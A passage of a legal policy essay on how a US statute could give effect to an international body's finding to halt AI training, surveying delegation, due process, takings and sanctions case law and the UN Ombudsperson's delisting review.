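The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, phases out methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. Its member countries can agree to exempt uses they consider critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also attached conditions, including that countries should take available stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored large stockpiles and so breached the members' decisions.

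The group first had to show that the rule threatened its own members. Experts estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. The judges accepted that this was enough for the group to sue. A group seeking to enforce a halt finding would have more trouble, because nobody can calculate the risk from an AI training run with comparable confidence.

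NRDC then lost on the merits in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol, and NRDC argued that they also had to be consistent with the parties' later decisions. Judge Randolph disagreed. If those decisions were law, he wrote, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. He preferred to read the Act and the Protocol as creating a political commitment that governments enforce by negotiation. He wrote that if the United States joined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, "no one would say" that American law had changed.

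The example is a little unfair, because his imaginary treaty doesn't specify how to save fuel or provide for later decisions, whereas the Protocol expressly provided for the parties to decide on critical uses. Judge Edwards agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He reasoned that nothing in the Protocol indicated that the decisions bound domestic courts, and that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting it.

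The constitutional warning attracted the most attention. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a comment on the international law blog Opinio Juris, said "everyone seems pretty taken with" it. But the judges avoided deciding the constitutional question, and a law journal's note on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classes the passage as dicta, which do not bind later courts. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for delegating too much power in the 1930s, though those cases didn't involve a foreign body.

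Congress had used two other techniques for the same treaty, and Randolph described both without objecting. It defined the Protocol to include "adjustments", which are changes to the treaty's timetables that the parties can make without ratification. This meant Congress accepted some future international decisions in advance. It was more cautious about methyl bromide. After the parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop producing and consuming the chemical by 2005, Congress ordered the EPA to follow the schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

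Fixing a date in this way avoids the delegation problem, because Congress knows exactly what it is enacting. But a fixed date can't give effect to a halt finding that an international body has yet to make. Congress could do that by accepting future findings in advance, though this would raise the delegation question that *NRDC* left open.

Congress may be able to give an international finding legal effect through a conditional statute, like the tariff law the Supreme Court upheld in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Under that law, duties applied once the president found that another country was treating American goods unfairly. Congress had written the rule, and the president only determined whether its condition was met. A statute could similarly ban training above a capability trigger that Congress had defined and let someone else decide whether a project had reached it. This would be easiest to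 defend if an American official made that decision, using the international body's finding as evidence. If the finding applied automatically, the government could still argue that the body was only finding facts, but that argument would be weaker if the body could also change the trigger.

### Challenging the American order

Once an American order exists, the affected person can challenge it like any other government act. The result depends on which statute the government used, how much evidence it has and whether the person has constitutional rights in the United States.

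Kadi also went to court in the United States, where the Treasury had frozen his assets on 12 October 2001, five days before the UN listed him. The Treasury acted under an executive order in which President Bush had invoked two statutes. The United Nations Participation Act allows the president to carry out economic measures decided by the Security Council. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows him to block property after declaring an emergency over a serious threat that comes substantially from abroad. The American freeze therefore did not depend on Kadi's UN listing.

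The US Treasury gave Kadi considerably more opportunity to contest his listing than the EU did. His lawyers met Treasury officials at least four times, and he submitted three long witness statements and a forty-one-page reply to a five-page letter of questions. In March 2004 the Treasury refused to delist him, explaining its decision in a twenty-page memorandum that drew on a record of over 2,800 pages and on classified material. He sued in 2009, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi v. Timothy Geithner, et al* (2012).

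The judge asked only whether the Treasury's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for federal agencies, and was more deferential than usual because the case involved national security. The Treasury needed a "reason to believe" that Kadi had supported terrorists. The judge read classified evidence that Kadi was not shown, which IEEPA allows. He doubted that Kadi, a Saudi living abroad, could rely on the US Constitution, because it was unclear whether Kadi had any property in the United States. But he assumed that Kadi could, and held that the Treasury had met the Fifth Amendment's requirement of due process by notifying him after the freeze and letting him reply in writing.

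Sixteen months later the EU's highest court ruled for Kadi on largely the same allegations. It applied a stricter test, but much of the difference in outcome probably comes from the evidence. The Commission had only the UN's summary, whereas the Treasury had compiled its own file, which the judge could read in full. A US government that carried out an international finding without seeing the evidence behind it would be in a weaker position in court than the Treasury was.

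American organisations have done better. The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while investigating whether to list it. In a 2010 ruling on remedies, *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Dev., Inc. v. Geithner*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio restated the Treasury's errors. The Treasury had used criteria that were too vague, given inadequate notice and no meaningful chance to respond, and limited the charity's access to its own money to pay lawyers. The judge also treated the freeze as a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. The Charity & Security Network reports that he borrowed a comparison from an Oregon case, reasoning that if holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes is a seizure, so is freezing all of an organisation's assets indefinitely. In February 2012 a federal appeals court held in the Oregon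 case that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant once the freeze had removed the risk that the money would disappear.

An American AI developer would resemble KindHearts more than Kadi, because it would clearly have constitutional rights. An order to stop training might not by itself count as a seizure, because the developer would keep its computers and could use them for other work. The Fourth Amendment argument would be much stronger if officials sealed a data centre or took away a model.

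### What *Ralls* added

The Ralls Corporation bought four companies that were developing wind farms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, concluded that the deal threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. At that time, the government typically gave buyers no information, classified or unclassified, about its reasons, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

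The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the process behind it. According to the case's headnotes, courts will read a statute as barring constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended it to. The due process claim also did not become a political question beyond the courts' reach merely because it involved national security.

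The court found that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. According to the law firm alert *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), Ralls was entitled, before losing its property, to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence on which the president had relied, and an opportunity to rebut it. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. It sent the case back so that Ralls could receive due process, after which the president could in principle reissue the same order.

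*Ralls* would probably help a developer more than any other case discussed here, because a halt order, like the order in that case, would rest on a security judgment that courts are reluctant to second-guess. It suggests that Congress could not avoid a due process claim just by adding a clause that made the order final. But it would not give the developer a right to have a court decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

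### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

A president who wanted to carry out a halt finding quickly would probably look first at the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It gives the president broad power to "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property and dealings in it, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. An American company training a model on its own computers in Texas might have no such property, though a foreign investor or a foreign owner of the chips could change that. The president could use the United Nations Participation Act only if the halt came from the Security Council, and that act too mainly covers economic relations and communications involving foreign countries.

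In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court also limited IEEPA, holding by six votes to three that it does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners and up to 145 per cent on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, attributes the ruling mainly to the principle that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the separate power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

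A developer could cite the tariff ruling as a warning against finding large new powers in an old emergency statute. The government could answer, fairly convincingly, that the statute provides for prohibiting transactions but does not mention the power to impose tariffs. An American developer seems to have a better argument in the statute's requirement of a foreign interest.

The case also shows how long an unlawful order can stay in force. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their own judgments (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs remained until the Supreme Court decided. The government had announced the broadest of them in April 2025, about ten months before that decision. A developer that won its case after a similar delay might find that competitors in countries outside the agreement had passed it.

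### What the TikTok case gave the government

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is better for the government, because Congress had acted. In April 2024 it made it unlawful to provide services such as app stores and hosting to TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the statute violated the First Amendment right to free speech. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the statute's main aim, keeping the data of some 170 million American users from China, was unrelated to what people said on the app. They gave substantial weight to the government's national security predictions, even though the government could not show that China had already misused the data in the way it feared.

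A government defending a halt statute would rely on the Court's deference to national security predictions in *TikTok v. Garland*, since the danger from a model that hasn't been trained yet is also a prediction. It would also point out that the Court upheld the TikTok law on the public record, without needing the classified evidence the government had filed. A developer would reply that the ruling was limited to an app controlled by a foreign adversary, and that Congress had given ByteDance 270 days to sell. An immediate halt imposed on an American company would have neither feature. The Court also did not decide whether training a model counts as speech.

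President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok statute in 2025. So even a statute that the Supreme Court has upheld may not stop AI training if the president doesn't want it stopped.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts have long applied this to some regulations as well as to seizures. If a regulation permanently removes all economic value from land, the owner is usually entitled to payment. In other cases, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

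*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the main authority on whether temporary bans on land use require compensation. A planning agency set up by California and Nevada stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that they were owed compensation for the period of the ban. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a temporary ban does not destroy the land's whole value, because the value recovers when the ban ends. Judges must therefore weigh the circumstances of each case. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

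A halt on AI training would usually be easier to defend than the Tahoe ban, because the developer could still sell its existing models and rent out its computers. But land holds its value during a moratorium much better than computer chips do, and an unfinished model may be worth little after a year in which rivals have moved on. A developer could therefore argue that the reasoning in Tahoe, that property recovers its value once a ban ends, does not apply to it. This argument has some force if the halt is long, but very little if it lasts only a few weeks.

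A takings claim also wouldn't normally stop the halt. In Kadi's American case, the judge dismissed the claim partly because it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money. He added that a freeze is not a taking, since it is temporary and leaves ownership unchanged, though an earlier judge had suggested that a very long freeze might become one. In practice, takings law affects how much a halt would cost the government, which could reduce that cost by setting an end date and allowing other uses of the equipment.

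### The chemical weapons statute

Congress has already had to reconcile an international body's powers over private companies with the US Constitution. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to enter chemical plants, including private ones. An American company could object that a search without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, and the inspectors' immunity would make it hard to sue them for damage or stolen secrets.

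The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 deals with both problems. The government must first ask the plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a breach, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Act also lets companies claim against the United States for property taken or harm done by American officials or by the international inspectors, whom the companies could not sue.

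This arrangement is a useful precedent because it places an American judge between the international body and the company without giving the judge power over the treaty. However, a halt finding would need more than this arrangement provides. Inspectors can enter and take samples, but the Act gives the OPCW no power to close a plant, and Congress itself wrote the criminal ban on chemical weapons.

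### What a halt statute would need to contain

As of October 2026, no US statute was known to give effect to a halt finding. Congress would have to pass one if a treaty merely obliged the United States to comply, because under *Medellín* US courts could not enforce such a treaty without legislation. A self-executing treaty could in theory bind developers directly, but lawyers generally think a treaty cannot create a crime by itself, so a halt with criminal penalties would still need a statute.

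To avoid IEEPA's limits, the statute would have to prohibit the training itself and apply to developers and the data centres that serve them, whether or not a foreigner has an interest in their property. Congress should also define the capability trigger in the statute and specify which international body and which type of finding count, because in *NRDC* the phrase "consistent with" a treaty did not cover later decisions made under it.

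The hardest drafting choice is what legal effect a finding should have in the United States. Automatic effect is fast and keeps the country in compliance, but it carries the greatest risk under the delegation doctrine. Leaving the decision entirely to the president removes that risk but makes the finding little more than a recommendation. A middle course seems the most defensible, in which an American official would have to issue the order within a few days after confirming that the body had acted within its powers and that the evidence supported its finding on the statutory trigger. If the official could not confirm this, there would be no order, and the United States might be in breach of the agreement. Some risk of breach is unavoidable if an American official is to make the legal decision.

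The official would also need access to the body's evidence, including enough unclassified material for the developer to answer, because otherwise the developer would have an easy claim under *Ralls*. In an emergency the notice and hearing could come after the order, as they did in Kadi's case, but they would have to come quickly. The statute should name one court to hear challenges. In the tariff litigation the lower courts disagreed about which court had jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court sent the Learning Resources suit back to be dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Congress could also decide whether the halt stays in force during the case, when it expires unless renewed, and where a developer can claim compensation.

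If Congress wants anyone besides the government to be able to enforce a halt, it has to provide for that expressly, since the plaintiffs in *Diggs v. Richardson* failed even though the State Department's view of the law supported them. Congress can also override a halt later by statute. In *Diggs v. Shultz*, an earlier case about Rhodesia, the president had carried out a Security Council embargo by executive order, but the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce it because Congress had since passed a statute overriding the obligation.

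## When does a court accept an international body's own review as sufficient?

A court hearing a challenge to an internationally ordered measure can decline to review it for as long as the international body offers a fair review of its own. This approach, known as equivalent protection, keeps the body's decisions from being reopened in dozens of countries and gives the body a reason to treat people fairly. European courts developed it mainly for organisations with their own court or appeals board. The UN Security Council has no court for people on its sanctions lists, but since 2006 it has created procedures for requesting removal. How courts have responded to those procedures indicates what they will accept in place of a judge.

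### Germany's conditional restraint

In 1967 the German trading company Internationale Handelsgesellschaft obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal. European Community rules required a deposit, and the company lost part of it because it did not export the full amount in time. After the Court of Justice upheld the rules in 1970, a Frankfurt court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether they breached rights in the German constitution.

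The constitutional court ruled in May 1974 that German judges could test Community law against those rights as long as the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights of its own. Lawyers call the decision *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". The company still lost, because the court found that the deposit rules did not breach the constitution.

In *Solange II*, a 1986 case about mushroom imports, the same German court said it would refrain from reviewing Community law for rights violations as long as the Community's general standard of protection held. The court had earlier asked for a written catalogue of rights. The Community still had no binding one, but the court accepted the comparable protection that the Luxembourg judges had developed through their rulings.

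Since then the presumption has been hard to rebut. In 2000, in a dispute over banana imports, the German court held that a challenge was inadmissible unless it showed that the Community's protection of rights had fallen below the required level generally, not just in one ruling. The court later made an exception for human dignity, which it will protect in an individual case. Hovell (2016) points out in *Kadi* that the *Solange* decisions combined a threat of disobedience with a dialogue between two legal systems. The Community knew roughly what it had to do to end the threat.

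### What the Strasbourg court presumes

The European Court of Human Rights took a related approach in *Waite and Kennedy* (1999). The applicants were two computer programmers whom outside firms had supplied to the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When the work ended, they sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary labour had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts upheld the claim.

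The Strasbourg judges found no breach of the right to a court. A material factor was that the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The men could have gone to the agency's appeals board, which was independent of its management, or sought compensation from the firms that had hired them out. These alternatives did not have to match a German labour court. The Srebrenica case later confirmed that immunity can apply even without such an alternative.

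*Bosphorus* (2005) set out a fuller test, in a case that also began with UN sanctions. Bosphorus, a Turkish charter airline, had leased two Boeing 737s from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them while it was in Dublin for maintenance, under a Community regulation implementing a Security Council resolution against Yugoslavia. Nobody accused Bosphorus of evading the sanctions. The Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the regulation covered the aircraft. The airline then complained to the European Court of Human Rights about losing its lease.

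The Strasbourg court ruled unanimously for Ireland. It held that a state may carry out duties that come from membership of an international organisation if the organisation's protection of fundamental rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's, meaning comparable but not necessarily identical. The court considers both the rights the organisation recognises and how it enforces them. If both meet this standard and the state had no discretion, the court presumes that the state complied with the Convention. The presumption is rebutted if the protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient".

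The judges found the Community's protection equivalent because national courts could refer cases to Luxembourg, even though private companies could seldom sue there directly. They did not examine whether the Security Council's procedures gave equivalent protection, because they treated the Community regulation as the legal basis for seizing the aircraft.

The *Bosphorus* presumption is easier to rebut than the German one, because applicants can rely on a failure in their own case. Even so, the European Court of Human Rights did not find it rebutted until 2021. In that case, France had surrendered a man to Romania under a European arrest warrant, although French courts had solid information that he risked inhuman prison conditions there. Outside the EU, the court has accepted fairly modest safeguards. In 2009 it rejected a NATO employee's complaint that NATO's appeals board had heard the case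 in private, finding that the lack of a public hearing did not make the procedure manifestly deficient.

### A compulsory tribunal in sport

Two rulings in the summer of 2025 concerned the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which already works much like a court. It hears appeals against sports federations and gives binding, reasoned awards. Athletes and clubs seldom choose it freely, because federations require them to accept it in order to compete. The Swiss Federal Court can set aside CAS awards, but only on narrow grounds.

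Caster Semenya, a South African runner and two-time Olympic 800-metre champion, challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone level to compete in certain women's events. In 2019 a CAS panel found by a majority that the rules were discriminatory but necessary and proportionate, although it had concerns about how they would work in practice. The Swiss Federal Court dismissed her appeal in 2020. It considered only whether the award was incompatible with public policy, a ground it interpreted very narrowly.

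On 10 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had breached Caster Semenya's right to a fair hearing. A federation had imposed the arbitration on her, the Court of Arbitration for Sport had exclusive jurisdiction, and the dispute concerned fundamental rights. The Swiss court therefore had to review the award with "particular rigour", and it had not done so. The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the federation's testosterone rules were lawful. It declared her discrimination complaint inadmissible because it fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction.

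Three weeks later, on 1 August, the EU Court of Justice decided the case of RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club. The club had sold an investor a share of its players' future transfer fees, which FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits. FIFA fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering new players for several transfer periods. CAS largely upheld the penalty, the Swiss Federal Court dismissed the club's appeal, and a Belgian appeal court then treated the award as final.

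The EU judges held that a national court may not treat such an award as final unless a member state court has first been able to review it effectively. The review must cover EU public policy, which includes the competition rules and free movement. The court must check how the arbitrators interpreted those rules, what consequences they drew and, where necessary, how they classified the facts. It must also be able to grant interim relief and end an infringement. Advocate General Ćapeta had wanted national courts to review awards against the whole of EU law, but the judges did not require this or a new trial of the facts.

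In these judgments, the courts accept that CAS can decide disputes, but not that its rulings on fundamental rules are final. The European Court of Human Rights objected that the Swiss court's review was not thorough enough, which Switzerland can correct. The EU Court of Justice's objection is more structural, because only courts of member states, and therefore not Swiss courts, can refer questions to it. A tribunal outside the EU would have the same problem even if its procedures were perfect.

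The rulings do not apply directly to the UN, because FIFA and World Athletics are private associations whose rules have no priority under Article 103 of the UN Charter. Judges also tend to defer more on terrorism than on sport. But if a compulsory tribunal that holds hearings and issues binding awards must accept close review by a court, a UN office that can only make recommendations has a weak claim to lighter review.

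### Why the UN did not qualify in 2008

The EU judges could have applied a form of equivalent protection in Kadi's first case. Hovell recounts that Advocate General Maduro proposed one, writing that "courts ought not to be institutionally blind". Maduro would have respected the primacy of Security Council resolutions if people had equivalent protection of their fundamental rights at the UN, but he found that they did not.

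At that time the UN could offer only the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat that the Security Council had set up under Resolution 1730 in December 2006. According to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025), the office received delisting requests and forwarded them to the relevant sanctions committee without assessing their merits. On a repeat request, it checked only whether there was new information. The committee still decided by consensus.

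The Court of Justice gave two reasons for not deferring to the UN's re-examination procedure. It held that the existence of such a procedure could not give the EU measure general immunity from review, which suggests that no procedure would be enough. But it also held that this procedure clearly lacked the guarantees of judicial protection, which suggests that a better one might be enough.

Some scholars therefore read the judgment as a worldwide version of *Solange I*. Hovell thinks this distorts it, because the judges did not try to start a dialogue with the Security Council or look for standards that the EU and the UN shared. The court's second reason supports the *Solange* reading more than she allows, but her criticism of the lack of dialogue is fair. The German court had at least said in 1974 that it wanted a catalogue of rights, whereas the UN had to guess what would satisfy the EU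 court. The General Court came closer to *Solange* in 2010, when it expressly tied full review to the shortcomings of the UN's procedure.

### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1904, which created an independent Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson. People on that list now send their requests to the Ombudsperson, and the Focal Point handles those from the other sanctions regimes.

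The Ombudsperson first collects information from governments, then puts questions to the petitioner and usually interviews him in person. The Ombudsperson then sends the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation, based on whether there is enough information today to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. The process can take more than a year. Yassine Chekkouri's petition went to the committee in June 2023, the Ombudsperson submitted the report the following April, and the committee decided to delist him in August 2024. He received formal notice on 6 September, more than fourteen months after the process began.

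At first a single committee member could block a delisting. Prost proposed changes, and since Resolution 1989 of June 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends delisting comes off the list unless all fifteen members agree to keep it on. A member who disagrees can instead ask to send the matter to the full Security Council. By January 2025 neither the committee nor the Council had overturned a recommendation to delist, according to Biersteker and van den Herik. They conclude that the Ombudsperson offers an effective remedy in practice, though not in law.

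Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia and then the Ombudsperson, reported in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) that his office had accepted 111 petitions since its creation. The committee had decided 102 of them after the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31. As a result, 66 individuals and 28 entities had come off the list.

By February 2019 the committee had granted 57 of 74 delisting requests, or 77 per cent (United Nations, 2019), but it granted only 14 of the next 28. The early requests probably challenged many of the weakest listings from 2001 to 2003, when the committee examined proposals least carefully, but this is difficult to check because the reports are confidential.

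States can also delist people and groups for political reasons, without going through the independent Ombudsperson. Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council's work, recorded that the committee removed the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group, in February 2026. The UN had delisted Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, the previous November.

### Why the EU court still found no judicial protection

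By the time the Court of Justice gave its second Kadi judgment in July 2013, the Ombudsperson had already helped get Kadi off the UN sanctions list. The judges acknowledged that the UN had improved its procedures but held that they still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. They wrote that a listed person must be able to get a court to declare the listing unlawful, so that the measure is "retroactively erased from the legal order". Such a ruling could restore the person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation.

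The Ombudsperson can only make recommendations, and a delisting applies only from the day it happens. As Ombudsperson, Malanjum wrote in 2024 that his analysis looks at the information as it stands now and "does not constitute a review of the initial decision" to list someone. Even if he concludes that the evidence never showed a link to Al-Qaida, he puts that finding in a confidential report, so it does little for the petitioner's public reputation. He suggested publishing redacted reports in successful cases, but recognised that governments might then share less information.

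A petitioner who loses cannot appeal and, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, can only file a new request with additional relevant information.

The Ombudsperson's independence was also incomplete, and an EU judge in his position would have grounds to complain. According to his published remarks, he told the committee in November 2023 that he was not a UN staff member but an "expert on mission", with no managerial authority over his staff and no UN travel document. Some states do not recognise UN immunities without that document, so he may lack immunity when he travels to interview a suspected terrorist. A year later he reported that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage the staff independently but that "full autonomy has not been achieved".

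Hovell thinks the court dismissed the Ombudsperson too quickly in its 2013 judgment, whose findings do not mention the office by name. She argues that due process depends on context and that the office is better than a court at reviewing secret intelligence. The Ombudsperson looks at present circumstances, whereas a court looks back at the decision under challenge. The office builds expertise and can make arrangements with governments to see confidential material. Fifteen states had made such arrangements when she wrote, and by September 2024 there were 22, plus one ad hoc arrangement.

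The Ombudsperson's access to evidence is the best argument for accepting her review as sufficient, given how little evidence the Commission had in Kadi's case. But her access has limits. In the two cases completed in the six months to September 2024, seven states never answered her office's requests for information. A state's failure to answer does not count against the petitioner, so governments that want to keep a name on the list have a reason to reply.

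A person who mainly wants his bank account back is probably better off going to the Ombudsperson, because a UN delisting ends the duty to freeze his money everywhere. An annulment in Luxembourg covers only the EU and may last only until the Commission adopts a new regulation. Someone who wants a public finding that he should never have been on the list needs a court. The 2013 judges could have recognised the Ombudsperson's strengths and still insisted that a court be able to make such a finding, perhaps by examining a listing less strictly once the Ombudsperson had reviewed it. Instead, they treated the absence of a court as decisive, which left the UN with no standard short of a court to aim for.

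### Has the Ombudsperson replaced the courts?

If people on the UN's Al-Qaida list now get a fair review from the Ombudsperson, who started work in 2010, fewer of them should need to sue. Biersteker and van den Herik tested this by counting legal challenges to UN listings worldwide since 2000, and found 51. Eighteen predate the Ombudsperson, and all but one of those were against Al-Qaida listings. Of the 33 since then, 14 concerned terrorism listings and 19 came from people or companies under other regimes, such as those for Libya, Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

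They report no challenge to an ISIL or Al-Qaida listing since 2016. By their count, all 17 challenges since 2017 concerned other sanctions regimes, whose targets cannot use the Ombudsperson. They take this as evidence that the Ombudsperson's office works and that courts increasingly recognise it as a place to seek redress.

The pattern is real but less clear than this. Their annex contains 50 cases, not 51, and one of the 17 it dates to 2017 or later is an Al-Qaida case, the failed appeal by Al-Faqih and others in litigation that began earlier. The annex includes Youssef's earlier challenge to a British freezing order but omits his later challenge to Britain's new sanctions regulations, which the High Court rejected in November 2021. For consistency, it should have included both. Youssef went back to court after the Ombudsperson had recommended keeping him on the list, which suggests that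 the office does not end litigation by people it turns down.

The figure for the other regimes should also be read with caution. Seven of the 17 cases involve Iranian companies, and at least two of these, Bank Tejarat and the National Iranian Tanker Company, were on the EU's own sanctions list, not the UN's. Three more are separate rulings in Aisha Qadhafi's long dispute, which the annex counts individually. The contrast between the regimes therefore rests on a small number of parties.

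Several other things could explain why Al-Qaida cases have stopped. Many of the people who sued in Luxembourg lived in Britain, where the EU regulation has not applied since the end of 2020. Al-Faqih and Al-Ghabra lost in 2015 and 2016, which would have discouraged others with similar cases. Istrefi (2019), in *The Policy Effects of the Decisions of European Courts on Targeted Sanctions*, suggests that people may have stopped suing because EU judges cannot obtain the evidence needed for a proper review. This seems more plausible for claimants who want a court to establish the truth than for those who want to win, because under the 2013 test missing evidence counts against the authority.

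The number of petitions is the most useful check on whether claimants simply moved from the courts to the Ombudsperson. If they had, petitions should have held steady while lawsuits fell. The office received 51 petitions in the roughly three and a half years to January 2014 (United Nations, 2014). It accepted only 60 more over the next ten years, and none between late March and late September 2024. Malanjum thought that many listed people might not know about the procedure. Some of those added more recently may also be fighters in hiding who have no European bank account to unfreeze.

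The Ombudsperson probably explains part of the fall in litigation, because the office delisted dozens of people who had good reason to sue. But petitions and lawsuits would also both fall if fewer people were willing and able to contest their listing, and the figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

### The lists without an Ombudsperson

In 2024 about 60 per cent of the UN's listings, 520 out of 864, fell outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. Qadhafi's case is an example. The EU Council lost its appeal against her in April 2023, but the judgment did not affect the UN list. She went to the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support, and in October 2023 the sanctions committee lifted her travel ban but left her assets frozen. In 2008 the EU judges had thought that a person should not have to depend on that kind of help from their government.

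Many states wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to every sanctions list. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Haitian gang leaders in October 2022, it stated an "intent to consider" letting them use the office. A year later it referred instead to developing fair procedures, including through the Focal Point.

Resolution 2744, which the Council adopted unanimously on 19 July 2024, took the more modest route. The new Focal Point will have up to four months to gather information from governments and UN experts, then two months for an exchange between them and the petitioner. It will then send the committee a confidential report that sets out the main arguments but cannot include a recommendation. Without a recommendation, the rule that a name comes off unless every member objects cannot apply, so one government can still keep a person on the list. Biersteker and van den Herik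 call the reform a significant step but consider the procedure substandard, and they fear it may come to be seen as the norm because it covers far more sanctions regimes. They suggest that the Focal Point write its reports so that an impartial reader can see the implied recommendation.

The reform started slowly. When the Council voted for it, it asked the Secretary-General to appoint the new Focal Point within three months (United Nations, 2024). He first had to consult the Council's new working group on sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024). In May 2025, ten months after the vote, the United Nations' *procedures for delisting* still described the appointment as a future event and stated that the new rules would apply only after it. It is unclear whether the office was working by October 2026. In early August 2026, Council members had still not agreed on that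 year's chairs for the committees that would receive the Focal Point's reports, and the month's Council president had to stand in at a meeting of the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee.

### Did the courts weaken the Security Council?

Critics accuse the EU courts of damaging the sanctions system they were trying to improve. According to Hovell, the experts who monitor the Al-Qaida sanctions for the Security Council warned that rulings such as *Kadi* had put the regime "at a crossroads". If an annulment had stood, it would have opened what she calls an "EU-sized hole in the sanctions net".

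She nevertheless argues that the 2008 judgment strengthened the Council. When the Council began to target individuals, it turned down help from the UN's own lawyers, saying that listing raised "no legal issues". Criticism from the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and human rights experts had little effect for years, but the EU courts could threaten non-compliance. In her view, *Kadi* was the most important single cause of the Ombudsperson's creation, and the office made the Council's decisions better informed and easier for states to defend. She sees the 2008 ruling as justified civil disobedience, but thinks the court was wrong in 2013 to turn an exceptional act into a permanent rule.

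The sanctions committee also faced pressure from states. Istrefi describes a US diplomatic cable of March 2008, which WikiLeaks later published, about Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, the Belgian couple on the list. Belgium's ambassador, who then chaired the committee, had told the Americans that many states were reluctant to propose names because they saw little chance of getting anyone removed later. The American diplomat thought the point worth considering, because a list without new names would become irrelevant. The committee delisted the couple in July 2009. In September 2009 the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted to stop applying sanctions to people who had spent years on the list without a trial or an independent remedy, and the committee delisted Youssef Nada the same month.

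Timing alone does not prove that either form of pressure worked, and Istrefi accepts that nobody can identify the decisive cause in the Belgian case. But the Belgian ambassador's argument undermines the charge against the courts. Even before the Court of Justice ruled, governments were losing confidence in the list because it was unfair.

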